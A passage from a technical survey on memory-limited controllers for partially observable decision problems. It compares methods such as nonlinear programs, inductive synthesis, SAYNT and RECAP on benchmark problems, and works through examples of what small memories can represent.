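If the controller chooses $a$ in $m$, the right-hand side is zero, so the agent must take $a$ whenever it is in $m$, whatever the hidden state. If it does not choose $a$, the constraint has no effect, because the total discounted time is only $1/(1-\gamma)$. Solvers for such programs give a bound on how far the current solution could be from the best one, and they find the best one given enough time. This can take too long to be practical, so a published controller usually comes with a value and a size but no proof that it is the best of that size.

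### What small controllers achieve

Amato and colleagues compared their nonlinear program with other methods on four standard problems. In Tiger-grid, Hallway and Hallway2, a robot with poor sensors and unreliable movements looks for a goal. In Tag, it chases an opponent it can see only when both are in the same square. PERSEUS, a belief-based method, computes good actions for a sample of beliefs and uses flat surfaces to describe the value of the rest. The numbers in brackets are counts of memory states, or of flat surfaces for PERSEUS.

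| Problem | PERSEUS | Bounded policy iteration | Biased version | Nonlinear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger-grid | 2.34 (134) | 1.81 (1,500) | 2.22 (120) | 2.14 (32) |
| Hallway | 0.51 (55) | 0.51 (1,500) | 0.51 (43) | 0.49 (25) |
| Hallway2 | 0.35 (56) | 0.28 (1,500) | 0.32 (60) | 0.29 (18) |
| Tag | −6.17 (280) | −9.18 (940) | −6.65 (17) | −8.14 (7) |

The sizes understate the controllers' advantage, since an agent using PERSEUS must also keep updating its exact belief. On the three navigation problems, the nonlinear program reached 91, 92 and 83 per cent of the best value from any method. The results in the table are for a version of the program in which every memory state except the starting one has a fixed action. This version can be solved with more memory states than the full program, which was limited to two on Tag.

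These sizes depend on the search method as well as the problem, so they do not show how much memory a problem requires. On Hallway, ordinary bounded policy iteration used 1,500 memory states to reach a value that the biased version reached with 43. Better searches may still find smaller controllers than the ones in the table.

Small controllers do better when the task never ends. Amato and colleagues also ran the original versions of Hallway and Hallway2, in which the robot returns to the start after reaching the goal, with discount factors of 0.999 and 0.99. They compared their program with HSVI2, another belief-based method, which they stopped after an hour. On Hallway, a controller with 18 memory states scored 51.98, and HSVI2 scored 48.45 with 112 surfaces. On Hallway2, a controller with 13 memory states scored 1.97, and HSVI2 scored 1.18 with 2,540 surfaces. HSVI2 builds its plan one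 step at a time and needs many steps when the distant future matters, whereas a controller can repeat a short routine forever. HSVI2's lower scores therefore reflect the time limit and don't show that exact beliefs are a poor basis for acting.

### Actions that depend on the latest observation

The controllers in the last table are Moore machines, which means the action depends only on the memory state. In a Mealy machine, the action may also depend on the latest observation. Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein compare the two in *Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs*. A Mealy machine can reproduce any Moore machine of the same size by ignoring the latest observation when choosing an action, so the best Mealy machine of a given size is never worse than the best Moore machine. It can also be much smaller. If the best policy depends only on the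 latest observation, a Mealy machine needs just one memory state, while a Moore machine may need one for each observation.

On the benchmarks, the Mealy version always did better than the Moore version. It is harder to search for in one respect, because its value depends on a memory state, a hidden state and an observation, which adds equations to the nonlinear program. It also changes the comparison with beliefs, because a Mealy machine with one memory state can respond to its surroundings even though its memory contains no information about them. Its behaviour may therefore look informed when the function test has nothing to check.

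The timing of memory updates also matters. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023) give a small problem in *Search and Explore* where the best controller with two memory states reaches the goal in 12 steps on average if it can use the next observation to choose its next memory state. If it must choose before that observation arrives, the best average with two memory states is 14 steps, and a controller needs at least four memory states to average 12.

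### Searching whole families of controllers

Inductive synthesis, which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2022, is related to branch and bound. It starts with a family of deterministic Mealy controllers and, as before, finds the best policy for an agent that sees the hidden state. If even this agent cannot beat the best controller found so far, the method discards the whole family. If the agent acts the same way in all hidden states that a real controller could not tell apart, its policy is itself a controller and the best in the family. Otherwise the method splits the family at a choice where the agent's actions conflict.

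When a controller fails, the method can also look for a small part of it that is enough to explain the failure, then discard every controller that shares this part.

The conflicts also show where memory would help. In one slippery maze, two squares look the same, but the robot should go right from one and left from the other. No controller with one memory state is guaranteed to reach the goal. The method adds a second memory state for that observation, then does the same for another ambiguous observation. The resulting controller takes 7.17 steps on average, and more memory would not improve it.

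For some problems, this kind of search proves that a controller is the best possible. On a version of Hallway that counts steps to the goal, Andriushchenko and colleagues examined every deterministic controller with one memory state in less than a second. The best takes 18.5 steps on average, while an earlier method spent 900 seconds on an almost identical problem and found only a rule that takes about 22.2. On a small grid, adding four memory states gave a success probability of 0.93, which equals an upper bound and is therefore globally optimal.

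Such proofs are still uncommon. By default, the method considers only choices that the imaginary agent made somewhere, which is much faster but can miss the best controller. With this restriction, a search using three memory states reduced the average on Hallway to 14.9 steps, but did not prove that no better three-state controller exists.

### The same belief in two memory states

These methods do not require a memory state to correspond to a belief. Kutay and colleagues write that the nodes have no "required relation to the belief". The value equations ensure that the controller's value is correct, and the other constraints ensure that it can make its choices without seeing the hidden state. Any controller that satisfies both is a candidate, and candidates are compared only by value.

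Bernstein and colleagues observe that an agent can hold the same belief twice while in different memory states, and this happens with the lock controller. An agent that remembers all its presses always knows the stage. After pressing red once, it is certain that the lock is at stage 2, and the controller is in "green". The controller presses green, which does nothing to the lock, and moves to "red". The agent is still certain of stage 2, but the controller now presses red. The controller fails the function test because the same exact belief occurs with two memory states and two different actions.

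Adjusting the controller cannot remove this failure, because no deterministic controller with two memory states opens the lock in fewer than four presses. Staying in "red" at random does not help either. If the controller moves from "red" to "green" with probability $p$, it needs $2+p+1/p$ presses on average, which is lowest at $p=1$. A controller with three memory states passes the test because it can use one state for each stage.

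Even so, the lock controller's memory states are reasonable rough beliefs. During a run, "red" occurs once at stage 1 and once at stage 2, so it represents an even split between those stages. "Green" represents an even split between stages 2 and 3. Pressing red changes the split from stages 1 and 2 to stages 2 and 3. Pressing green then either opens the lock or shows that the lock was at stage 2.

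One can divide the beliefs into two convex regions, with "green" covering those in which stage 3 has a probability of at least one quarter. The controller then moves exactly as a rounding scheme would. Its actions are also sensible for both splits, although pressing red would be equally good from the second split because either button leads to an average of two presses in total. The controller therefore passes the rounding test, and it also passes the conditional test. Like the tiger counter that cannot go above a lead of two, it fails the function test because it does not keep everything the agent has learnt.

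A search can also find a controller whose memory is a simple part of the exact belief. Meuleau and colleagues tested their algorithms on a row of eight squares with a loading point at one end and an unloading point at the other. The agent earns a reward for each delivery but cannot tell the middle squares apart or see whether it is loaded. The optimal controller has two memory states. In one, the agent moves towards the loading point until that point appears, and in the other, it moves back until the unloading point appears.

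An agent that remembers everything always knows its position and whether it is loaded, so it holds 14 different beliefs on each round trip, seven while loaded and seven while empty. The controller remembers only whether the agent is loaded, which is all it needs to choose a direction. Each belief always occurs with the same memory state, so the controller passes the function test.

The same kind of search can thus produce a controller that passes the function test and one that fails it. Amato and colleagues report value, size and running time, which are not enough to distinguish the two. Kumar and colleagues' program already provides the distribution that the conditional test requires, which is the time spent in each pair of memory state and hidden state divided by the total time in that memory state. Passing that test would mean little for a stochastic controller from the nonlinear program,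 however, because any controller that a small change cannot improve passes it automatically.

Rewriting a computed controller in a readable form is another way to find out what it remembers. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does this using decision trees for the parts of a policy that do not change over time and a Mealy machine for switching between them. The new form performs as well as the original controller and makes it easier to see which events cause the agent to change its behaviour.

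### Combining search with exact beliefs

Methods that track exact beliefs can fail on problems that are easy for methods that search among controllers, and vice versa. In one of two examples from Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, the agent should always take the same action, which leads to the target in four steps on average. Controller search finds this controller in under a second. But the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs, and a belief-based tool that examined 1,000 of them found a controller that needs about 4.1 steps.

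The other example has only nine reachable beliefs, so the belief-based tool solves it easily. The best controller has three memory states. The search covered about 20 billion candidates but needed only 545 checks because it ruled out whole families of them. It found the best controller after 105 checks and used the rest to prove that no better one exists.

SAYNT combines the search for small controllers with the belief-based method, alternating between them. The search first finds a small controller. The belief-based part then starts from the initial belief and uses Bayes' rule to find the beliefs that can follow, giving each its own memory state. When time runs out, SAYNT switches to the small controller at each unexplored belief $b$, starting it in the memory state $m$ that maximizes $\sum_s b(s)V(m,s)$.

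When the small controller starts, each of its memory states is the best starting point for a convex region of beliefs, as in Hansen's controllers. After that, the small controller changes memory states by its own rules, and its memory state need not be the best one for the current belief. The combined controller therefore has some memory states that represent exact beliefs and others that need not represent any belief.

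In turn, the search receives a list of the actions that the belief-based policy uses after each observation, and first tries controllers restricted to those actions. If the policy uses three different actions after the same observation, the search may allow three memory states for that observation. In the example with 20 billion candidates, this reduced the number of checks to about a tenth.

Combining the two approaches can greatly reduce the number of steps needed. On Lanes+, a problem built to be hard for both, the belief-based tool alone achieved an average of 18,870 steps, and the search alone found a controller with two memory states that averaged 8,223. With this controller to fall back on, the belief-based tool reduced the average to 6,471. Alternating further between the two lowered it to 4,805, which is optimal.

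One second of belief exploration helped the search raise its reward on the navigation problem 4x5x2 from 0.94 to 2.03. According to RWTH Aachen's *Paper in FMSD Journal*, a longer version of the work for the journal *Formal Methods in System Design* integrates belief exploration and the search more tightly and extends the experiments.

SAYNT produces two controllers, one based on beliefs and one found by search. The table shows some results from 2023. The sizes in brackets count the entries needed to store a controller's rules, so they are larger than the number of memory states.

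| Problem | What is measured | Belief-based controller | Searched controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes+ | Steps (fewer is better) | 4,805 (8,100) | 6,591 (34) |
| Hallway | Steps (fewer is better) | 12.55 (2,000) | 15.46 (86) |
| Query-s3 | Reward | 511.3 (7,700) | 509.5 (26) |
| Refuel-06 | Probability of success | 0.67 (84) | 0.67 (156) |
| Tiger-95 | Reward | 50.38 (58) | 31.61 (48) |

On Query-s3, the controller found by search earns almost the same reward as the belief-based one with about one three-hundredth of the entries, so most of the distinctions between beliefs that the larger controller stores barely affect the reward. On Tiger-95, a variant of the tiger problem, the belief-based controller is only slightly larger but earns much more, so the search missed a good controller of nearly the same size. The search was also somewhat disadvantaged because, by default, it considered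 only controllers that choose their next memory state before the next observation arrives.

The gains from combining the methods suggest that the two approaches fail for different reasons. Belief exploration runs out of time and space when too many beliefs are reachable, and a poor fallback controller then lowers the value of everything it has explored. Controller search still works when infinitely many beliefs are reachable, but it can fail to find a good controller among the candidates even when the agent can reach only nine beliefs. The gains are not evidence that the memory states found by the search track beliefs. The search receives lists of actions and suggestions about where to add memory, but no probabilities, and the belief-based part uses only the values of its fallback controller, whatever that controller's memory states represent.

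## Tracking a position, and controllers built by rounding beliefs

In at least one problem, the best small memory is a coarse version of the exact belief. Kutay and colleagues study an agent that tracks its position on a cycle, and prove that no memory of the same size does better than one storing the remainder of the position. They first derive a limit on the reward of any controller with $B$ bits, and this limit depends on which beliefs require different actions.

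### Beliefs that require different actions

Confusing two beliefs does no immediate harm if the same action is best for both. Kutay and colleagues therefore look for beliefs that a controller does worse by confusing. They fix a time step $t$ and label some regions of beliefs from 1 to $N$. The labelling is a decision witness if it meets two conditions. First, for every labelled belief, any action other than the best one given the current observation must lose at least some margin $\eta$, even if the agent acts perfectly afterwards. Second, beliefs with different labels must have different best actions.

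In the tiger problem, the labels could be "sure enough that the tiger is on the left", "sure enough that it is on the right" and "too unsure to open a door". Beliefs near a boundary get no label because two actions are almost equally good there.

When the belief has a label, the agent can be sure of acting correctly only if its memory and the current observation together identify that label. Let $\Theta$ be the label, $o$ the current observation, $m$ the memory state, and $E_t$ the event that the belief has a label at step $t$. Then every controller with $B$ bits loses at least

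$$\gamma^t\,\eta\,\Pr(E_t)\,\min\left(\frac{H(\Theta\mid o,E_t)-I(\Theta;m\mid o,E_t)-1}{\log_2 N}\right)_+$$

compared with an agent that has unlimited memory. The terms have these meanings:

- $\gamma^t$ discounts a loss at step $t$ back to the start.
- $\eta$ is the least that a wrong action can lose.
- $\Pr(E_t)$ is the probability, under this controller, that the label matters at step $t$.
- $H$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, once the agent has seen the current observation. It is $\log_2 N$ if the labels are equally likely and the observation is no help, and zero if the observation gives the label away.
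- $I$ is the part of this uncertainty that the memory removes, which is never more than $B$ bits.
- The 1 and the $\log_2 N$ come from Fano's inequality, a standard result that converts remaining uncertainty into a minimum probability of guessing wrong. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

The minimum is over every way of summarising the history in $2^B$ values. The total loss is a discounted sum over steps, and the term for each step is the shortfall of the chosen action from the best action at the exact belief. No term can be negative, so a lower bound on the discounted loss at one step is also a lower bound on the total. One can also add up witnesses for several steps.

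Fano's inequality works for any problem but can be weak. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely labels, the observation doesn't help and the agent has two bits of memory. Fano's lower bound on the error rate is then $(10-2-1)/10$, or 70 per cent. Counting gives a stronger bound. Four memory states can produce at most four different guesses, so the agent is wrong in at least 1,020 cases out of 1,024. With eight labels, Fano's bound is zero, while counting still gives an error rate of at least one half.

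The general bound is zero whenever $N$ is at most $2^{B+1}$, because the memory can then sort the labels into pairs, which leaves at most one bit of uncertainty, and the formula subtracts one bit. Since each label needs its own action, a problem must have more than $2^{B+1}$ actions for the bound to be positive. The tiger problem has three actions, so one bit of memory is enough to make the bound zero.

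The bound also allows the memory to be any summary of the whole history, whereas a real controller must compute each memory state from the previous one and the latest observation. It lets the controller change its rules at every step, which gives it a clock that uses no memory, like the one that helped the agent with one memory state. The result therefore holds for controllers with or without a clock, but a controller that must use its own memory to track time may lose much more.

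### Eight places and four memory states

The tracking problem has a cycle of $K$ places, numbered from 0. The agent starts at a random place, which it sees. At each later step it moves by a whole number of places from $-w$ to $w$, all equally likely. With probability $q$ it then sees a beacon that identifies its place, and otherwise it sees only the size and direction of its last move. It guesses where it is and earns 1 if it is exactly right. The guess doesn't affect how the agent moves or what it sees.

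An agent that remembers everything always knows where it is, because it can add up its steps since the last beacon. So it earns 1 at every step, for a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The labels of the decision witness are the $K$ places, and the margin is 1.

An agent with $B$ bits is also right whenever it sees a beacon. When it sees only a step, all $K$ places are equally likely whatever the size of the step. For a given step size, its guess depends only on its memory state, so it has at most $2^B$ different guesses and is right with probability at most $2^B/K$. The loss per step after the start is therefore at least $(1-q)(1-2^B/K)$. Kutay and colleagues prove that if $2^B$ divides $K$, some controller loses no more than this, so the smallest possible loss is exactly

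$$\frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\left(1-\frac{2^B}{K}\right).$$

With eight places, a beacon one time in five and a discount factor of 0.9, the formula gives these values:

| Bits | Memory states | Loss | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

### Why remainders work and blocks do not

The controller that attains the bound with four memory states stores the remainder when the agent's place is divided by 4. Kutay and colleagues call it a quotient-propagation controller and describe it in terms of subgroups, but on a cycle of eight places it only has to keep this remainder up to date. A beacon at place 5 sets the memory to 1. If the agent then sees a step of +1, the memory becomes 2, so the agent must be at place 2 or 6. It guesses one of the two and is right half the time. Later steps change the remainder in the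 same way, and a move from place 7 to place 0 changes it from 3 to 0. The remainder therefore stays correct however long the agent goes without a beacon.

The cycle could instead be divided into four blocks of neighbouring places: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7. A block also leaves two possible places, so the first guess after a beacon is equally good, but the old block and the step do not always determine the new block. Suppose the memory holds the block of 0 and 1 and the agent sees a step of +1. The agent is now at 1 or 2, which are in different blocks, so whichever block the controller stores may be wrong.

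The errors build up until the next beacon. If each step is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and the controller chooses at random when the two possible places fall in different blocks, its guesses are right with probability 0.50 on the first step without a beacon, 0.33 on the second and 0.28 on the third. It earns 5.12 in total, compared with 6.4 for the remainder controller. A better rule for choosing between blocks can keep the probability at 0.50 on the second step, but no rule can do so on the third, even with a clock.

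A coarse belief therefore has to be updatable from itself. If $c(b)$ is the coarse version of belief $b$, and $b'$ is the belief that follows action $a$ and observation $o$, there must be a function $u$ with

$$c(b') = u\bigl(c(b),a,o\bigr).$$

The remainder, unlike the block, satisfies this equation, but only because 4 divides 8. On a cycle of nine places, a step of +1 from place 8 leads to place 0, and both have remainder 0 when divided by 4, whereas every other step of +1 raises the remainder by one modulo 4. An agent on that cycle could instead store the remainder after division by 3. Without a beacon, it would be right one third of the time, while the counting bound allows four ninths. The exact formula for the loss does not cover such cases.

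Memories of recent observations satisfy the equation too, since the agent can drop the oldest observation and add the newest, but they may hold the wrong information. In another example from Kutay and colleagues, a hidden label is 0 or 1 and stays fixed until a reset, which happens after seven steps at the latest. The agent sees how long ago the last reset was and gets a noisy reading of the label at each step. A three-bit memory is enough for optimal guesses if it counts the readings of 1 since the reset, but not if it stores the last three readings. The best guess is 0 after the readings 0000001 and 1 after 1110001, but both sequences end in the same four readings, 0001.

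Exact updating is not enough by itself either, as Hellman and Cover's two-coin problem shows. The exact belief depends only on the lead of heads over tails, and an agent with three memory states could store the remainder when that lead is divided by 3 and update it exactly forever. But in the long run each remainder is equally common whichever coin is in use, so the agent's error would be 0.5, compared with almost 0.308 for the sticky counter. On the cycle, an exactly updatable memory happens to be as useful as any memory of its size can be, but with the coins the controller has to give up exact updating to retain any information about which coin is in use in the long run.

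### A coarse belief that confuses distant places

The remainder controller passes all three tests from the first section. Once the agent has seen its starting place, its exact belief always puts all its probability on one place, and each place has only one remainder. Passing the function test is informative here because many different histories lead to the same place.

The controller also passes the rounding test. Remainder 1 stands for an even split between places 1 and 5, and a step of +1 turns this into an even split between 2 and 6, which is exactly what remainder 2 stands for. The regions are convex because each belief is assigned to the remainder whose two places have the highest combined probability. The even split is the true distribution of places given the memory state, so the controller passes the conditional test too.

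The remainder is still an unusual kind of rough belief, because it narrows the agent's position down to two places on opposite sides of the cycle instead of a single area. Storing the remainder is optimal only because every wrong guess earns the same reward. Suppose the agent instead earned $1-d/4$ for a guess that is $d$ places away from the truth. For any guess, the distances to two opposite places add up to 4, so an agent that knows only the remainder earns 0.5 on average whatever it guesses, the same as an agent with no memory. An agent that stored the block would earn 0.875 on average on the first step after a beacon. The best coarse belief therefore depends on the reward as well as on the movements.

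The exact result also requires every reading to arrive. Kutay and colleagues allow a reading to be erased with probability $p$, and their controller leaves its memory unchanged when this happens. The witness then covers only the steps at which the agent has received every reading since its last beacon, because otherwise the exact belief may not be certain. If one reading in ten is erased in the example with eight places and two bits, they prove that the smallest possible loss is between 2.4 and 5.0. Part of this range arises because they assume, for the upper figure, that an agent with unlimited memory would still always be right. Both bounds approach 3.6 as $p$ approaches zero.

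### How RECAP chooses its stored beliefs

In most problems nobody knows a coarse belief that can be updated exactly, so Kutay and colleagues built RECAP to look for one that comes close. It follows the cycle from the first section: it corrects the stored prediction, acts, predicts one step ahead and rounds. It rounds to the nearest stored prediction, measuring the distance between two distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities.

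Before each correction, RECAP mixes 2 per cent of a uniform distribution into the stored prediction. The stored prediction may assign zero probability to the agent's true hidden state. Without the mixing, an observation from that state could have probability zero, and Bayes' rule would divide by zero.

The stored predictions come from a sample of 256 that an agent tracking the exact belief could hold. Some are within two steps of the start, some come from runs in which the agent mostly acts well, and the rest come from runs with random actions. RECAP picks $2^B$ of them to minimise a score with three parts:

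- Coverage, with a weight of 0.2, is the average distance from a sampled prediction to the nearest stored one.
- Closure, with a weight of 0.3, compares the exact prediction one step later with the stored prediction that the controller would have moved to by then.
- Regret, with a weight of 0.5, is the average loss from choosing the action that suits the stored prediction instead of the one that suits the exact belief.

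Closure measures how far the coarse belief is from being updatable without the full belief. Regret is large when one memory state combines beliefs that require different actions, which is the idea behind the decision witness. A large penalty also discourages stored predictions that rule out observations the agent could receive. RECAP begins with predictions that are far apart, then tries replacing them one at a time and keeps any replacement that lowers the score. Like most of the searches in the last section, it can stop at a local optimum.

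RECAP could not build the remainder controller. In the tracking problem without erasures, an agent that tracks the exact belief always knows where it was one step ago. It never bases a prediction on an even split between opposite places, so the sample never contains the predictions the remainder controller needs. A memory can be a coarse version of the exact belief even if its representatives are beliefs that an agent with full memory would never hold.

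RECAP also chooses actions as if the agent were about to recover its full memory. Its planner looks three steps ahead and values everything after that as if the agent had the exact belief. Its estimates therefore leave out the advantage of a deliberately wrong action, like the one that kept the agent in step with its clock on Sinha and Mahajan's chain.

### A guarantee that does not cover the experiments

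Kutay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on RECAP's loss. This limit adds up the errors from planning only a few steps ahead, from mixing in the uniform distribution and from rounding. Predicting one step ahead never increases an existing error, but updating on a signal with Bayes' rule can. Suppose a rare hidden state always produces a certain signal and the common state produces it 1% of the time. If the rare state has a probability of 0.02 but the stored prediction gives it 0.01, the signal raises these to 0.67 and 0.50, so the error grows from 0.01 to 0.17.

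If $e_t$ is the distance between the exact and the stored prediction at step $t$, the proof shows that

$$e_{t+1}\le \Lambda e_t+\beta+\rho,$$

where $\beta$ is the largest error from the mixing, $\rho$ is the largest rounding error in one step, and $\Lambda$ limits how much Bayes' rule can magnify an error. The discounted sum of these errors is sure to stay finite only if $\gamma\Lambda$ is below 1.

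With 2 per cent mixing, the formula for $\Lambda$ gives at least 98, so the theorem applies only to discount factors below about 0.01. A second version, without mixing, needs a discount factor below one half. Navigation problems usually have discount factors around 0.95, so neither version guarantees anything for them. The evidence for RECAP on such problems comes from the experiments.

### Eleven benchmarks

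Kutay and colleagues compared RECAP with six other methods on eleven standard problems. All the methods used the same planner and number of memory states, and each result is an average over 3,000 runs. The last column gives the planner's result when it tracks the exact belief.

| Problem | Hidden states | Memory states | RECAP | Best rival | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paint | 4 | 4 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
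| marking | 9 | 4 | 2.73 | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| saci_s12 | 12 | 4 | 14.65 | 14.65 | 14.65 |
| line4_2goals | 4 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| shuttle | 8 | 8 | 32.94 | 28.23 | 32.94 |
| network | 7 | 8 | 272.62 | 275.60 | 290.10 |
| 1d_noisy | 4 | 8 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| query_s2 | 9 | 8 | 355.80 | 355.43 | 356.43 |
| mini_hall2 | 13 | 16 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 4x4 | 16 | 16 | 3.71 | 1.48 | 3.73 |
| 4x5x2 | 39 | 16 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.08 |

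RECAP was best or tied for best on nine of the eleven. On shuttle, where a spacecraft carries goods between two stations, eight stored predictions were enough to match the planner that tracks the exact belief. A controller can therefore round its beliefs without measurable loss, even when the rounding is not designed to be exact. On query_s2, RECAP led by only 0.37, and the standard deviation between runs was about 36, so that result is better treated as a tie.

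The three parts of the score seem to work best together. An alternative method that minimised only the distance to the sampled predictions scored 24.83 on shuttle and 0.54 on 4x4. Two others, one grouping predictions by what they led to one step later and the other by the values of the available actions, scored between 27 and 29 on shuttle and about 1.4 on 4x4. The method that used action values beat RECAP on 1d_noisy, where it equalled the exact belief.

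The memory limits were not very tight. Seven of the eleven problems had at least as many memory states as hidden states. The line4_2goals problem has only one observation, so the agent learns nothing as it acts, and its best plan is a fixed sequence of actions. This plan needs no memory under the definition that Kutay and colleagues use for their lower bound, because that definition includes a free clock. RECAP uses the same rules at every step, so it needs its memory states to keep its place in the sequence. The general lower bound is also zero on all eleven problems, because a positive bound would require more than eight actions even at the smallest memory budget, and none of the problems has more than six. We therefore cannot use the bound to determine whether RECAP's remaining losses are due to the memory limit or to how it uses the memory.

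### The missing comparison

The experiments mostly compare ways of rounding beliefs with one another. Five of the six methods compared with RECAP also store a set of predictions and differ from RECAP only in how they choose it. The sixth remembers recent observations, then looks up the average belief that goes with them and acts on that. Kutay and colleagues did not include a controller from any of the searches in the last section, which can use memory states that match no belief.

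Older results make the comparison possible for 4x5x2, in which an agent finds its way around a two-floor building. The collection *POMDP Example Domains* lists this problem as 4x5x2.95. *Isomorph-free Branch and Bound Search for Finite State Controllers* and *Incremental Policy Iteration with Guaranteed Escape from Local Optima in POMDP Planning* both report searches for small controllers on a problem of that name. It has the same 39 hidden states, four actions and four observations as the one in RECAP's experiments, and no policy can earn more than 2.08 on it, so it appears to be the same problem.

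| Method | Memory states | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | 16 | 0.60 |
| Best of RECAP's rivals | 16 | 0.10 |
| Branch and bound | 5 | 2.02 |
| Bounded policy iteration | 12 | 1.68 |
| Nonlinear program | 12 | 1.99 |
| Incremental policy iteration | 10 | 2.08 |

A searched controller with five memory states thus earns more than three times as much as RECAP with sixteen. The searched controllers were also more restricted in that their actions depended only on the memory state, while RECAP's could also depend on the latest observation. Bounded policy iteration and the nonlinear program were less restricted in one way, because they could randomise. But being free to use any memory states does not guarantee success. In the experiments of Grześ and colleagues, bounded policy iteration with only five memory states averaged 0.55, slightly less than RECAP.

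The most successful search, incremental policy iteration, uses different beliefs from RECAP's. It takes one memory state $m$ at a time and computes $P(s\mid m)$, the discount-weighted distribution of hidden states given that memory state. It treats this distribution as a belief and finds the action and next memory states that would be best for it if the rest of the controller stayed the same. This applies the reasoning behind the conditional test to improve a controller. On 4x5x2, the search reached the highest possible reward in about seven seconds.

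A change that looks best for $P(s\mid m)$ also alters the distributions for the other memory states and can make the whole controller worse. Grzes and Poupart therefore add a step that evaluates the whole controller after each change and undoes the change if the reward from the starting belief has not risen. When no change helps, their method adds a memory state and continues.

Neither search paper compares the finished memory states with exact beliefs. The controller with five memory states might still pass the rounding test with representatives that RECAP missed or never sampled. The results on 4x5x2 show that sixteen memory states are more than enough for this problem, so RECAP's low reward there comes from how it rounds beliefs and chooses actions, not from the size of its memory.

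## Choosing between two food sources: every program with up to five memory states

A search usually ends with one controller, but others of the same size could be just as good and work quite differently. For one small problem, Ma and Hermundstad (2024), in *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, evaluated almost every deterministic controller with up to five memory states, which they call programs. They found 4,230 that do at least as well as a simple rule with two memory states. Only 58 of these (1.4 per cent) could have come from rounding the exact belief. This is good evidence that acceptable programs are varied, but much weaker evidence about the best programs.

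### Two ports that change places

An animal repeatedly chooses between two feeding ports, A and B. One port gives a reward with probability 0.40 and the other with probability 0.10. After each choice, the ports swap these probabilities with probability 0.05. The animal sees only whether it got a reward, and it tries to collect as many rewards per choice as possible in the long run. Experimenters have used tasks like this with people, monkeys, rodents and flies.

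The paper appears to swap two parameters. It gives an average reward of 0.3 and a contrast of −0.5 between the ports, which would make the reward probabilities 0.55 and 0.05. Random choice would then earn 0.30, but Ma and Hermundstad report 0.25. If the contrast is 0.3 and −0.5 is another parameter, twice the average reward minus one, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10, which fit the reported reward rates.

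A reward multiplies the odds that the chosen port is the better one by 0.40/0.10, or 4. An unrewarded choice multiplies them by 0.60/0.90, or 2/3. The chance that the ports then change places turns the resulting probability $q$ into $0.05+0.9q$. From even odds, one reward raises the probability to 0.77 and one unrewarded choice lowers it to 0.41. Even an endless run of rewards cannot raise it above 0.93, because the ports may have just changed places.

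Ma and Hermundstad computed the best strategy for an agent that tracks this belief, which is to choose the port that is more likely to be better. After a reward, the agent stays until it has failed three, four or five times in a row, depending on its earlier results. When it switches ports, the probability it assigns to the new port being better is at most 0.59, so it switches back after a single failure. It earns 0.316 per choice, while an agent that always knew the better port would earn 0.40.

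### Win-stay, lose-switch

The best program with two memory states repeats its last choice after a reward and changes ports after a failure. This rule is usually called *win-stay, lose-switch*. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* calls it value-free because it keeps no estimate of what each port is worth, and describes a noisy version that does the opposite with a small fixed probability.

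Let $x$ be the fraction of choices that the program makes at the better port. If it is there now, its next choice is also at the better port when it gets a reward and the ports do not change places, or when it fails and they do. The probability of this is $0.4\times0.95+0.6\times0.05=0.41$. From the worse port, the corresponding probability is $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.05=0.86$. In the long run,

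$$x=0.41x+0.86(1-x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{0.86}{1.45}\approx0.593.$$

The program therefore earns $0.4x+0.1(1-x)$, or 0.278 per choice. This is 0.028 more than random choice, while the ideal strategy gains 0.066.

Switching after every failure is only just worthwhile. Given its memory state alone, the program's current port is the better one with probability 0.593. A reward raises this probability to 0.85, and a failure lowers it to 0.493, which makes the other port slightly more likely to be better. The program therefore passes the conditional test, although it remembers only which port to choose next.

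### Why inference and action are hard to separate

With unlimited memory, a designer can treat inference and action separately, first working out how to update beliefs and then the best action for each belief. Ma and Hermundstad point out that no theorem guarantees that this procedure finds the best strategy when the agent has limited precision. In *A vast space of compact strategies for highly efficient decisions*, an earlier version of the paper, they made the stronger claim that limited resources make the separation impossible.

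An example with four memory states shows how the procedure can fail. Suppose a designer divides the range of beliefs the agent can reach into four equal bins. The midpoints, as probabilities that B is better, are 0.17, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.83. The agent chooses B for the upper two and A for the lower two. After each result, it applies Bayes' rule to the stored midpoint and moves to the midpoint nearest the updated belief.

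This agent never changes ports. A failure at 0.61 lowers the probability to 0.51, and the nearest midpoint is still 0.61. A failure at 0.83 lowers it to 0.73, which rounds back to 0.83. The same happens at port A, so the agent earns 0.25, no more than it would by choosing at random.

If the bins cover only 85 per cent of the range, the midpoints become 0.22, 0.41, 0.59 and 0.78. A failure at 0.59 now gives 0.49, which is nearer to 0.41, so the agent switches. A failure at 0.78 moves the agent down to 0.59. This program earns 0.299. Both designs use the same rounding procedure, so the designer has to know how the agent will behave over many steps to choose between them.

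### Counting the programs

In each program, every memory state has an assigned port and two outgoing arrows, one for a reward and one for a failure. With $M$ memory states, there are $2^M$ ways to assign the ports and $M^{2M}$ ways to draw the arrows. For five memory states, this gives 312.5 million combinations.

Most of the possible programs are duplicates or have unused parts. Ma and Hermundstad removed programs that differ only in how the memory states are numbered or how the ports are named. They also removed programs with memory states that can never recur or that could be merged without changing the behaviour, and periodic programs, which cycle through their memory states in a fixed rhythm. This left 268,536 programs.

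They calculated each program's average reward from the long-run joint distribution of memory state and hidden state, without simulating individual runs. They called a program good if it did better than win-stay, lose-switch, although their totals also include that rule itself. The results for each exact size are as follows:

| Memory states | Combinations | Distinct programs | Good programs | Good programs classed as Bayesian |
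|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 124 | 3 | 3 |
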